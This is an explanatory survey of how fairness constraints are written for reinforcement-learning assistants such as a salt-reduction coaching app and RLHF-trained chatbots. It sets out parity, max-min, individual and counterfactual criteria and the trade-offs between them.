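# Fairness constraints in reinforcement learning for personalised assistants: how they are specified and whether they prevent group disparities

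## How a personalised assistant learns, and how groups come to be served unequally

A personalised assistant adapts its advice, replies or settings to the person using it. Many of these programs are trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Training usually maximises the average reward over all users, so an assistant can earn a high average reward while serving some users badly. A fairness constraint limits the gap between groups of users, or guarantees each group a minimum, while the program still maximises its reward.

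Chatbots built on language models and apps that coach people about diet or exercise are personalised assistants in this sense. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) surveys other applications where researchers have studied fairness, including recommender systems, learning thermostats and service robots. Advertising systems and health programmes, though not assistants in the everyday sense, belong to the subject because they too choose an action for each person and because engineers and researchers have tried constrained policies in them.

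### A coaching app, step by step

*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a clinical trial of an app that helps adults with high blood pressure eat less salt. When a participant's phone detects that they have arrived at a restaurant or grocery store, the app either sends a reminder or sends nothing. For some participants, a learning algorithm makes that choice.

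The state is the information available to the algorithm at that moment: the time of day and week, the weather, the participant's activity as inferred by the phone, and whether the participant has opened the app in the past week. The two possible actions are to send a reminder and not to send one. The reward is 1 if the participant opens the app within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise. The policy assigns each state a probability of sending a reminder.

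Over time the rewards add up to a return. In the standard notation, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the expected return of a policy π is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, E stands for the average over chance, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A group's return is the average of this quantity over its members. If group g makes up a share α of the users, it contributes α times its own return to the overall figure.

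The general model for this kind of learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probabilities of each next state and reward given the current state and action. An action therefore affects both the immediate reward and the next state, which influences later rewards. For example, one reminder too many may lead a participant to ignore later ones, and a policy that maximises long-run return would not send it.

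A contextual bandit leaves out the second effect. The program observes a state (here called the context), acts and collects a reward, and the next context is treated as unaffected by that action. LowSalt4Life 2 uses a contextual bandit, as most such trials do. This is a simplification, because one of its context variables, recent use of the app, clearly depends on earlier reminders.

The algorithm also has to try actions whose value it does not yet know. The trial uses Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over the expected reward of each action, draws one value from each distribution, and takes the action with the highest draw. A poorly known action has a wide distribution, so the algorithm sometimes chooses it. For the first two months, the app sends reminders at 80% of arrivals to gather data. The algorithm updates each participant's policy at two months and four months.

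### Learning a reward from people's preferences

No sensor can measure whether a chatbot's reply was good, so developers train a second model to predict which replies people prefer and use its scores as the reward. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. They then show people pairs of replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit the reward model to their choices. Finally, they adjust the language model, which is now the policy, so that its replies score higher.

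The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(x, y) is the score of reply y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

When two replies have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that the person prefers the first. If the first reply scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the recorded pairs. This loss grows as the rejected reply's score rises above the chosen reply's. Adding the same constant to every reply's score changes neither the predictions nor the loss, because both depend only on the differences between scores.

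In the last step the policy maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ starting model).

The second term penalises the new model for moving away from the old one. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of replies has moved from the old model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a small β, the new model can move further to raise its score, including by exploiting the reward model's errors.

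Lambert points out that this set-up normally has no state transitions. The model receives a prompt, produces a reply and gets one reward, and the next prompt comes from a fixed dataset. Chatbot training is therefore usually a bandit problem too, with whole replies as the actions. Developers now add further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, so preference training is only one of several stages. The two kinds of assistant have also begun to merge. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) combines a contextual bandit, which picks the type of exercise message, with a language model, which words it for the user.

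### Which groups, and which gaps

Some groups are demographic, such as women, people over 65 or speakers of a dialect. Others are made up of people who want the same thing from an assistant. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of users who like detailed replies and users who like short ones. These groups may cut across age, sex and income, in which case an assistant that treats men and women alike can still fail everyone who wants short replies.

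Differences in preference sometimes coincide with differences between groups. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college admissions chatbot whose makers ask customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The answers vary with income, but the comparisons record only the preferences. Because most customers are well off and would rather see something else, the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. The majority gains a little and poorer students lose a great deal.

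A service needs demographic labels to measure a demographic gap, and many services do not have them. A service can infer preference groups by clustering users' behaviour, but *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cautions that such methods usually rely on stable, coherent groups, while real preferences shift and membership can be ambiguous.

Gaps between groups can arise in what people receive or in the outcomes that follow. Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of vaccines. Distributing them uniformly may not be fair, because age or a central position in a social network puts some people at more risk, and a policy that aims at equal outcomes has to allocate them unequally. Similarly, the salt app could send two groups the same number of reminders while only one group changes its diet, perhaps because the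 other shops where low-salt food is scarce. Fairness criteria differ in whether they equalise what groups receive or the outcomes.

### Why maximising the average leaves some groups behind

The first cause of unequal service is group size. If one policy serves everybody and a group makes up 5% of users, raising that group's return by ten points adds only half a point to the overall return, and a loss of 0.6 points for everyone else more than cancels it. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for the result, a low average error together with a high error for a small group.

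Preference training has the same weakness, because the reward model is trained without information about who made each comparison and so fits a mixture of all the judges' preferences. Suppose two groups differ by d in the probability that they prefer one reply to another. If the majority makes up 90% of the judges, the fitted probability is 0.1d from the majority's and 0.9d from the minority's. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) shows that the error for the minority grows steadily with the majority's share.

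Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured the effect with two groups of simulated users, whose choices GPT-4 supplied. They trained a single reward model on the pooled comparisons and varied the ratio of the groups. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70.4% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, that figure fell to 42%, which is worse than chance, while accuracy for the first group rose from 66.8% to 71.6%. Weighted by group size, overall accuracy rose from 68.6% to 68.9%, so an operator who watched only the average would have missed the smaller group's decline. The users were simulated and few, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism better than it measures the size of the effect among real people.

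Preference training does not even maximise average benefit, because a comparison records which reply a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when something hidden, such as income, influences the choices, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that a reply beats the others. In the Pell Grant case, mentioning the grant might be worth 10 points to the 20% of students who are poor and −1 point to the other 80%. The average benefit would be 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so the chatbot should mention it. But if everyone chooses the reply that suits them, 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning the grant, and the reward model learns to rank that reply lower. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the erasure of rare but important preferences among the expected failures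 of this kind of training. Researchers have proposed methods that represent several viewpoints, but according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), nobody has yet applied them to broadly available models.

The larger group can be the one served worse. In one dialogue experiment in *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), which scored replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, the majority's average scores were negative throughout, while the minority's were positive. The comparison is rough because the scores come from two separate reward models whose zero points may not match. Still, a constraint that simply favours the smallest group could help people who are already better served.

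A small group also supplies little data, which is a separate problem from its small weight in the average. Errors caused by scarce data shrink as the data grow, but a policy that had to compromise between groups would still favour the majority even with unlimited data. Errors from scarce data can also persist when the policy is free to treat each group differently. The designers of LowSalt4Life 2 expected two to four shop or restaurant visits per person per week, or roughly 17 to 35 yes-or-no outcomes per person before the first update. With so few outcomes, the algorithm has to rely on what it has learned from other participants. This works for people who resemble those participants but less well for people who don't, and when the first people enrol, the algorithm has hardly any data from others to use.

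*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) compares a contextual bandit run only on minority users with the same algorithm run on the whole population, and finds that the majority's presence can leave the minority better or worse off. How the minority fares depends a lot on how readily the algorithm tries options it has little data about. In a study of 88,666 job applications reported by Gajane and colleagues, a bandit algorithm with built-in exploration more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those it selected for interview, and also improved the quality of those selected. Conventional models trained on past decisions had kept choosing applicants from groups with a track record.

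More data will not help if the reward measures a group's benefit badly. Opening the salt app is a proxy for choosing low-salt food, which no sensor can detect. Gonzalez and colleagues recognise that this proxy becomes less accurate over time. A participant who has formed the habit no longer needs the app and stops opening it, so reminders appear ineffective in the algorithm's data. If one group forms the habit sooner, or looks up food in some other way, its measured return will be too low from the start.

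Reward models for chatbots have a similar fault with dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, both in mainstream American English and in a rule-based rewrite into African American Language. Every model ranked the rewritten pairs less accurately, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but favoured the reply that disclosed the PIN when the prompt and replies were in dialect. The rewritten text is a weakness of the study, because speakers had rated output from one of the rewriting tools as only moderately natural. The study also compared the raw scores of texts in the two varieties. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher when a program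 had produced the dialect text, but on pairs that people had written, 11 scored the dialect version higher, some of them negligibly.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that the direction of the gap was just as unstable. Ten reward models scored the same answers to the same problems, with each problem worded in either standard English or African American English. Eight of the models gave significantly different average scores for the two wordings. Pooled across models, scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for African American English on logic and planning. The effects were small. A bonus that depends only on the wording of the prompt does not change how replies are ranked, because replies are compared only with other replies to the same prompt. But it makes comparisons of returns between the two groups of speakers unreliable, since a gap could appear when both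 groups receive identical answers and be absent when they receive unequal ones.

Finally, a gap between groups can reinforce itself. A bandit observes the reward only for the action it took. If early reminders happen not to work for older participants, the policy sends them fewer, learns about them more slowly, and its estimate may stay wrong for a long time. The gap can widen further if poorly served users leave. Hashimoto and colleagues model a service that retrains on its remaining users, who are less likely to stay the worse it serves them. In their simplest case, the system must pick a single number for two equal groups, one wanting 1 and the other −1. Each user's loss is the squared distance from the number they want, and a fraction e^(−loss) of users stays for the next round. Choosing 0 gives both groups the same loss. If chance raises the first group to 55% of users, the choice with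 the lowest average loss moves to 0.1, the losses become 0.81 and 1.21, and 44% of the first group stay against 30% of the second. The next choice moves further towards 1. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the fair point is unstable in this case, so any small disturbance leads away from it. In a simulated classification task with two groups of equal size, almost no data from one of them remained after 500 rounds.

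The model concerns prediction and assumes that badly served people leave, though people with no alternative may stay. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that when people do leave, overall accuracy, the usual measure of success, can improve even as the gap between groups widens, because the worst-served people make up less and less of the average.

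## Ways to write a fairness requirement as a constraint

Most fairness constraints in this literature fit one template. Among all possible policies π, find the one that solves

maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ ε,

where J(π) is the expected return, D(π) is a measure of disparity, and ε is the tolerance, the largest disparity that the constraint allows. A guaranteed minimum fits too, with D as the shortfall below the minimum. Researchers disagree mainly about D.

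J and D can use different rewards. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a bank that profits from repaid loans while its applicants want loans. They maximise the bank's reward and apply the constraint to the applicants' reward. In the salt-reduction app described above, J could count how often people open the app while D compares how much less salt they eat.

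### Equal rates of action

Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, write demographic parity for two groups, A and B, as

P(aₕ = 1 | group A) = P(aₕ = 1 | group B) at every step h,

where action 1 is the favourable one, such as granting a loan. At each step, the policy must take the favourable action equally often in both groups. In the salt app, the average chance of a reminder at a participant's first shop visit would have to be the same for women and men, and likewise at the second visit and every later one. The policy could still choose which women and which men to remind. Since a learning algorithm has only estimates of these rates, Deng and colleagues allow a small gap at each step and shrink it as data accumulate.

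Demographic parity requires equal rates across groups, which can defeat personalisation when their needs differ. Suppose a reminder would help at 60% of group A's visits but only 20% of group B's, because many people in group B already know which foods to avoid. A perfectly personalised policy would send reminders at exactly those visits. To satisfy demographic parity, it could instead send them at 40% of visits in both groups. Group A would then get no reminder at a third of the visits where one would have helped, and half of group B's reminders would be useless. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection to equal university admission rates, which ignore any real difference in qualifications.

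The problem is worse when the groups have different preferences. Requiring equal rates of long replies for users who like detail and users who like brevity would remove the adaptation that both groups want. A chatbot's actions are whole replies to different prompts, so demographic parity makes sense only for some coarse feature of the reply, such as whether it is a refusal.

A practical advantage of demographic parity is that an auditor can check it from action logs and group labels without knowing what anyone needed. It may also be safer than personalisation if the records understate one group's needs.

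### Equal treatment of people with the same need

Equal opportunity compares only the people who should receive the favourable action. Deng and colleagues write it as

P(aₕ = 1 | yₕ = 1, group A) = P(aₕ = 1 | yₕ = 1, group B) at every step h,

where y = 1 marks a person who is truly qualified, for example someone who would repay the loan. Equalised odds adds the same condition for people with y = 0, so that the groups also have equal rates of unwarranted favourable actions. The perfectly personalised reminder policy satisfies both conditions. It sends a reminder at every visit where one would help and at no others, in both groups.

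Knowing y is difficult. Cimpean, Jonker and colleagues point out in *A Multi-objective Framework For Fair Reinforcement Learning* that a reward may indicate how suitable an action was without establishing whether it was correct. An employer finds out how good a candidate is only by hiring them and watching them work, so it never finds out about the people it rejected. A bank that investigates flagged card payments learns nothing about the unflagged ones unless it makes random checks or customers complain.

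This problem is harder for the salt app, because y = 1 would mean that a reminder changes what the participant does. For any one visit, the app can record what happens with a reminder or without one, but not both. Its operators would have to estimate need from many visits, and if that estimate were biased, the app could appear to meet the constraint while actually violating it.

Some papers use "equal opportunity" for a different rule. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as π(a | s, x) = π(a | s′, x), where s and s′ are different groups and x is everything else on record about the person. Under this definition, two participants from different groups with the same time of day, weather, activity and recent app use must have the same chance of a reminder. A policy can comply by not using group membership, but overall rates and outcomes can still differ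 between groups when the groups differ in x.

### Equal returns, and a name with two meanings

Return parity compares how much each group gains in total:

| J_A(π) − J_B(π) | ≤ ε for every pair of groups A and B.

Satija and colleagues use "demographic parity" to mean equal returns across groups, as do Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024) in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*. The term can also mean equal action rates.

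*Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) defines demographic parity as equal average cumulative reward for the users in each group. In its main example, an applicant's reward is 1 when the bank offers a loan and 0 when it does not, so equal returns mean equal rates of loan offers, averaged over time. Equal returns and equal action rates are no longer equivalent once the reward depends on anything besides the action.

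To illustrate the difference, suppose we could record whether each shop visit ends in a low-salt choice. Without a reminder, 10% of visits do in both groups. With a reminder, 40% do in group A but only 20% in group B, whose local shops stock little low-salt food.

| Policy | Visits with a reminder (A, B) | Low-salt choices (A, B) | Equal action rates | Equal returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same moderate rate | 50%, 50% | 25%, 15% | Yes | No |
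| More reminders for B | 33%, 100% | 20%, 20% | No | Yes |
| Always remind | 100%, 100% | 40%, 20% | Yes | No |
| Never remind | 0%, 0% | 10%, 10% | Yes | Yes |

"Satisfies demographic parity" could describe an app that follows the first policy or the second. Never sending reminders also meets both conditions but helps nobody, because neither condition specifies how well off the groups must be.

Such gaps between action and outcome also occur in practice. When Bian and colleagues analysed data from an entrepreneurship training programme, one demographic group's chance of getting an internship was nearly 20% lower than another's. They explain that even when a programme admits everyone on equal terms, transport problems, caring duties or unstable finances can keep some people from completing or benefiting from it. Similarly, an insurer can charge two groups the same premium but approve one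 group's claims less often.

Returns are harder to equalise than actions because the policy controls them only indirectly. Wen and colleagues prove that for some decision processes no policy achieves exactly equal returns. A solution always exists if the users' reward depends only on the action, as in the loan example, because the policy can offer every applicant a loan with the same probability. Wen and colleagues also prove that the best fair policy may have to choose actions at random, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. In the table, for example, reminding group A at a third of its visits requires some rule, such as a weighted coin, for choosing between otherwise identical visits.

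### Disparities that add up over time

Return parity compares totals, so a group that is badly served early on can make up the difference later. Stepwise constraints rule this out by limiting the gap at every step. Yin, Raab and colleagues, in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, place the limit on accumulated disparity instead. If Dₕ is the disparity at step h, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their problem is

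maximise E[ r₁ + … + r_H ] subject to E[ (1 − D₁) + … + (1 − D_H) ] ≥ c.

Rearranging the constraint gives E[ D₁ + … + D_H ] ≤ H − c, which limits the expected total disparity over H steps. The paper calls any excess over this limit "distortion".

One measure of disparity is the squared difference between the groups' rates of favourable action. If the sum of these squared gaps over 100 steps has a budget of 1, the salt app could keep a gap of 10 percentage points in reminder rates throughout (100 × 0.1² = 1), or have a gap of 50 points for four steps and none afterwards (4 × 0.5² = 1). Because a squared gap is never negative, a month that favours women does not cancel an earlier month that favoured men, whereas it could under return parity.

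Yin and colleagues chose this form so that a policy can accept short-term losses to bring the population to a better state. They also allow D to describe the population itself, such as the gap in the share of people who qualify for a loan. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) uses a constraint of this kind, requiring two groups' mean scores to differ by at most α after the policy has run. It argues for looking at the later state because equal selection rates, or equal rates among qualified people, can widen the underlying gap.

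A constraint can also compare the groups' improvements. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) defines "qualification gain parity", under which the policy must produce the same expected long-run gain in both groups. Suppose group A eats an average of 8 grams of salt a day and group B eats 10. If both groups cut their intake by 1 gram, they are still 2 grams apart. To equalise the final averages, the app would have to reduce group B's intake by 2 grams more than group A's.

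Whether a service counts as fair can also depend on how the measure combines time periods. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a measure that divides the total number of qualified people served in a group, across all periods, by the total number who qualified. Suppose 100 people in each group qualify for help in the first month and 10 in the second. The service reaches 90% of those in group A in the first month and 10% in the second, and the reverse in group B. Each group's monthly rates average 50%, so the service appears to treat the groups equally. The survey's measure instead gives 83% for group A (91 of 110 people) and 17% for group B (19 of 110).

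### Minimum rates and limits on the mix

Some constraints do not compare groups at all. Chen, Modi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, consider a system that picks one person at a time, such as a factory robot deciding which worker to hand a part to. They guarantee each person a minimum rate v:

Σⱼ q(j) · pₜ(i | j) ≥ v for every person i and every round t,

where q(j) is how often context j occurs and pₜ(i | j) is the chance of picking person i in that context. The guarantee covers the average over contexts, so the system may never choose a given worker for one type of task as long as it chooses them often enough for others. It costs nothing if each person is already the best choice in contexts that together come up at least a fraction v of the time. In simulations where one of two contexts came up only 10% of the time, performance began to fall once v exceeded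 10%.

A minimum rate suits a scarce resource. Reminders in the salt app aren't scarce, because sending one to a participant doesn't leave fewer for others, but the operators could still guarantee everyone a reminder on at least 20% of arrivals. This would protect people whom the algorithm had judged not worth reminding on little evidence, without requiring a record of their group. It would also send reminders to people who no longer need or want them.

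A minimum-rate constraint has a different meaning when the system chooses between options instead of people. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, observe that many such constraints guarantee exposure or reward to each option but do not compare the individuals who use the system. If the options are two kinds of message, a minimum rate ensures that the app uses both kinds, but not that any particular user sees both.

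Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, close this gap by limiting the mix of content for every type of user. They sort the content into groups Gᵢ and require

ℓᵢ ≤ Σ_{a in Gᵢ} pₜ(a | s) ≤ uᵢ for every content group i, every step t and every user context s.

In their example, no one's news feed may contain more than 75% Republican-leaning or 75% Democratic-leaning articles. A Republican reader could see 75% Republican-leaning articles and a Democratic reader 25%, and the system can choose freely within each category. If every user's share of a category lies between ℓ and u, the average shares of any two groups of users can differ by at most u − ℓ. Applying this limit requires labels for the content but not for the users. For instance, if the salt app kept every participant's chance of a reminder between 30% and 70%,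 the gap between any two groups would be at most 40 percentage points, even for groups that nobody had thought to define.

### Raising the worst-served group

The max-min objective replaces the limit on the gap with a different goal. Chakraborty and colleagues write it for language models as

maximise over π: min over groups u of E[ r_u(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ starting model),

where r_u is a reward model fitted to group u's preferences. The policy maximises the average score of whichever group scores lowest, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. They take the idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision.

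Maximising the lowest group return (the max-min objective) is the same as finding the highest guaranteed minimum, which is the largest c for which some policy satisfies J_g(π) ≥ c for every group g. *Projection Optimization* (2025) proves a version of this for language models, that a policy trained to reach a target close to the best achievable minimum comes close to the max-min solution.

A max-min objective needs no tolerance, but it does not limit the gap between groups. In the invented salt example, group B can reach at most 20% low-salt choices, and only with a reminder at every visit. The minimum is then 20% whether group A is reminded at a third of its visits (20% low-salt choices) or at all of them (40%). The designer therefore needs a second rule to choose between these policies, such as preferring the higher average. A max-min objective also compares rewards between groups, which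 is risky when the rewards come from separate models with arbitrary zero points.

### Comparing one person with another

The criteria for groups can hold while two nearly identical people get different treatment. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) proposed the standard condition against this. It starts from a distance d(x, x′) that says how different two people are for the purpose at hand, and requires the difference between their probabilities of each outcome to be no larger than that distance allows. Xue and colleagues write the condition for two actions as

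| p(x) − p(x′) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all contexts x and x′,

where p(x) is the probability of choosing action 1 in context x. A smaller L makes the constraint stricter. A policy can always satisfy it by treating everyone identically.

The salt app records whether a participant has opened it in the past week, so someone who last opened it six days ago can get a reminder while someone who last opened it eight days ago does not. If the distance were measured in days and L were 0.1, their chances of getting a reminder could differ by at most 20 percentage points, other things being equal. The policy would have to change gradually from "send" to "don't send", and people near the dividing line would sometimes get the action with the lower expected reward. The constraint limits only the probabilities, so two similar people can still get different actions when these are drawn at random.

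How to measure the distance between people is contested. Xue and colleagues let designers weight each variable according to the task, and those weights determine who counts as similar. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (2018) instead learns the distance from an overseer who points out pairs of people whose treatment was unfair. Its constraint compares only people who appear in the same round, whereas Xue and colleagues' constraint covers the whole space of contexts. Neither constraint directly limits gaps between groups, so both permit very different treatment of two groups with very different records.

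Another family of conditions is based on merit and forbids an algorithm from favouring an option over one with a higher expected reward. Wen and colleagues note that under one such condition for Markov decision processes, the optimal policy is always fair. The condition therefore constrains an algorithm while it learns but cannot correct a disparity that comes from maximising the reward.

### Had the user belonged to another group

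Counterfactual fairness also concerns individuals, but it compares each person with a hypothetical version of themselves. Wang and colleagues extend it to sequences of decisions. In simplified notation, they require

A counterfactual fairness constraint requires that the assistant's probability of taking each action at time t stay the same if the user's group membership Z were changed from z to z′ while the background variables U stayed the same:

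P( Aₜ[Z = z′, U] = a ) = P( Aₜ[Z = z, U] = a ) for every action a and every alternative value z′.

Here Z is the sensitive attribute, z is the person's actual value of it, and U stands for the background factors that the attribute did not cause. The policy must give the person the same chance of each action as it would if they belonged to another group. In this comparison, their past actions and U stay the same, but their other characteristics change as they would have if the person had belonged to that group.

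Wang and colleagues' motivating case is PowerED, a 12-week programme for patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week, a learning algorithm used patients' own reports of pain to assign each patient a short automated call, a longer recorded call or a 20-minute live call with a counsellor. The paper cites research in which Hispanic Americans often reported fewer pain conditions, for cultural reasons, despite greater sensitivity to pain. An algorithm not given patients' ethnicity could still assign Hispanic patients fewer live calls, because ethnicity can affect the pain reports it uses.

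The method estimates what each patient would have reported as a member of the other group. Suppose the average reported pain score is 4 in group A and 6 in group B. A patient from A who reports 5 is one point above the group average and would have reported 7 in B. A patient from B who reports 7 would have reported 5 in A. The policy receives both numbers, 5 and 7, for each of these patients and so treats them alike. Because this week's pain depends on last week's pain and treatment, the method has to estimate the hypothetical history week by week.

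This calculation assumes that individual variation is added to the group's average. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes a weaker assumption and matches ranks, so that a patient at the 70th percentile of one group corresponds to a patient at the 70th percentile of the other. Both methods still depend on a causal model that the data alone cannot confirm.

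Like demographic parity, counterfactual fairness prevents the policy from responding when the attribute really changes what a person needs. If salt were more dangerous for older participants because of their age, a salt app that was counterfactually fair with respect to age could not remind a high-risk 70-year-old more often than a 40-year-old who would have the same risk at 70. Counterfactual fairness fits cases like PowerED, in which the attribute distorts the record of a need, better than cases in which the attribute causes the need.

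### Constraint, penalty or correction

Researchers use "constraint" for several mechanisms. A hard constraint excludes every policy that breaks the limit. Celis and colleagues, for example, select content only from probability distributions that satisfy their bounds.

With a penalty, the algorithm instead maximises J(π) − λ · D(π), where J(π) is the reward, D(π) is the disparity and λ is a fixed weight. This rules out no policy, and a large enough gain in reward can outweigh any disparity. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* describes its method as constrained optimisation but includes the constraint in the training objective.

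A hard constraint and a penalty on the gap can give quite different results. In the salt example, with groups of equal size and the average rate of low-salt choices as the return, always sending reminders gives rates of 40% for group A and 20% for group B. A hard constraint with a tolerance of 5 points lowers group A's rate to 25% and leaves group B's at 20%. Under a penalty of λ per point of gap, each one-point drop in group A's rate lowers the average by half a point and reduces the penalty by λ points. The gap therefore stays at 20 points if λ is below 0.5 and closes completely if λ is above 0.5, so no weight reliably produces a gap of 5 points.

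Training methods based on Lagrange multipliers lie between the two. They also add a weighted term to the objective, but adjust its weight during training according to whether the limit holds. Cimpean and colleagues instead treat fairness measures as separate objectives alongside the main one, because stakeholders usually cannot say in advance how much performance they would trade for fairness. Decision-makers can then see the available trade-offs, though someone still has to choose among them.

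A correction adjusts the finished policy without changing the training objective, for example by raising one group's reminder rate and lowering another's until the two rates match. This is useful when an operator cannot retrain the system. In sequential settings, however, changing the reminders also changes how people behave later, so a correction calculated from their old behaviour may no longer fit.

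Designers can also intervene before training. Wang and colleagues alter the training data. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues adjust the rewards and observations that the algorithm receives, then let it maximise reward as usual. They compare this to bank regulation, which changes the conditions under which lenders decide. An assistant described as "trained under a fairness constraint" might have been trained using any of these mechanisms, but only a hard constraint makes the fairness limit part of the problem the algorithm has to solve.

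### What a specification has to settle

Even a precise formula leaves several choices open. A complete specification for the salt app would settle at least these:

- Which groups it covers. The designers must decide whether to protect demographic groups, preference groups or both, where to draw boundaries such as age bands, and whether to include combinations such as older women. With a few dozen shop visits per person, narrow groups soon become too small to measure.

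- Which quantity it limits, and whose interests that quantity represents. Reminders sent, app openings and salt eaten can give three different verdicts. In their insurance data, Bian and colleagues use company revenue as the quantity to maximise and customer welfare as the one to share fairly.

- What baseline it uses. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) compares every group with one reference group and proves that two other groups can then differ by as much as the sum of their tolerances. With a tolerance of 5 points and a reference rate of 50%, one age band could receive reminders at 55% of visits and another at 45%. The baseline could also be the previous policy. In one experiment in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025), unconstrained training raised the average rewards of two gender groups from 0.498 and 0.501 to 0.902 and 0.737. Both groups gained, so a rule against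 making anyone worse off would have approved the change, but the gap grew from 0.003 to 0.165.

- How large the tolerance is, and in what units. Reminder rates of 5% and 10% are only five points apart, yet one is double the other. For returns, the scale depends on the reward. Satija and colleagues tested tolerances on a simulated running robot, where a limit of 10,000 was too loose ever to matter and a limit of 1,000 forced a trade-off with performance.

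- Over what time span it applies. The limit can cover each decision, a recent window or the whole programme. It may also apply only to the finished policy or throughout learning. Satija and colleagues guarantee the latter, but they need a starting policy that is already known to be fair with some room to spare. The salt app starts by sending everyone reminders at the same fixed rate, so a limit on action rates would start to matter only at the first update.

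- Whether the policy may see group membership. Deng and colleagues allow a separate policy for each group, which makes equal rates or returns easier to reach but means treating people differently because of their group. Hiding the attribute avoids that, but other variables can still reveal it, as the pain scores did. The method of Wang and colleagues needs the attribute even after training, because it has to work out what the person's record would have been in another group. And if the policy never sees group membership, whoever checks a limit on group gaps still has to know it or estimate it.

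## Where fairness criteria conflict, and what a constraint costs

When groups differ in how often they need something, no realistic assistant can satisfy certain combinations of the criteria above. Even a single constraint can lower the average reward, leave every group worse off or slow down learning.

### Equal precision and equal error rates

Suppose an assistant predicts which users need a human adviser and offers them a talk with one. In group A, 50% of users need an adviser, compared with 20% in group B. The assistant's precision is the share of its offers that go to users who need an adviser. Its true positive rate is the share of users who need an adviser and get an offer, out of all who need one, and its false positive rate is the share of other users who get an offer. Equalised odds requires both rates to be equal across the groups. The operator may also want equal precision, so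 that an offer is equally likely to be useful in either group.

Suppose precision and the true positive rate are both 80% in each group. Among 100 users in group A, 50 need an adviser and 40 of them get an offer. Those 40 make up 80% of the group's offers, so another 10 offers go to users who don't need an adviser. The false positive rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. Among 100 users in group B, 20 need an adviser and 16 of them get an offer. Another 4 offers go to users who don't need one, so the false positive rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%.

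Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation. If p is the share of a group in need, PPV the precision, and TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates, then

FPR = p / (1 − p) · (1 − PPV) / PPV · TPR.

If precision and true positive rates are equal across groups, the false positive rates must be proportional to p / (1 − p), which is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. The operator can have any two of the three equalities but not all three. Raising group B's false positive rate to 0.20 would mean 16 useful offers and 16 useless ones, so its precision would fall to 50%. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 0.05 at the same precision would mean making offers to only 20% of the people in group A who need one.

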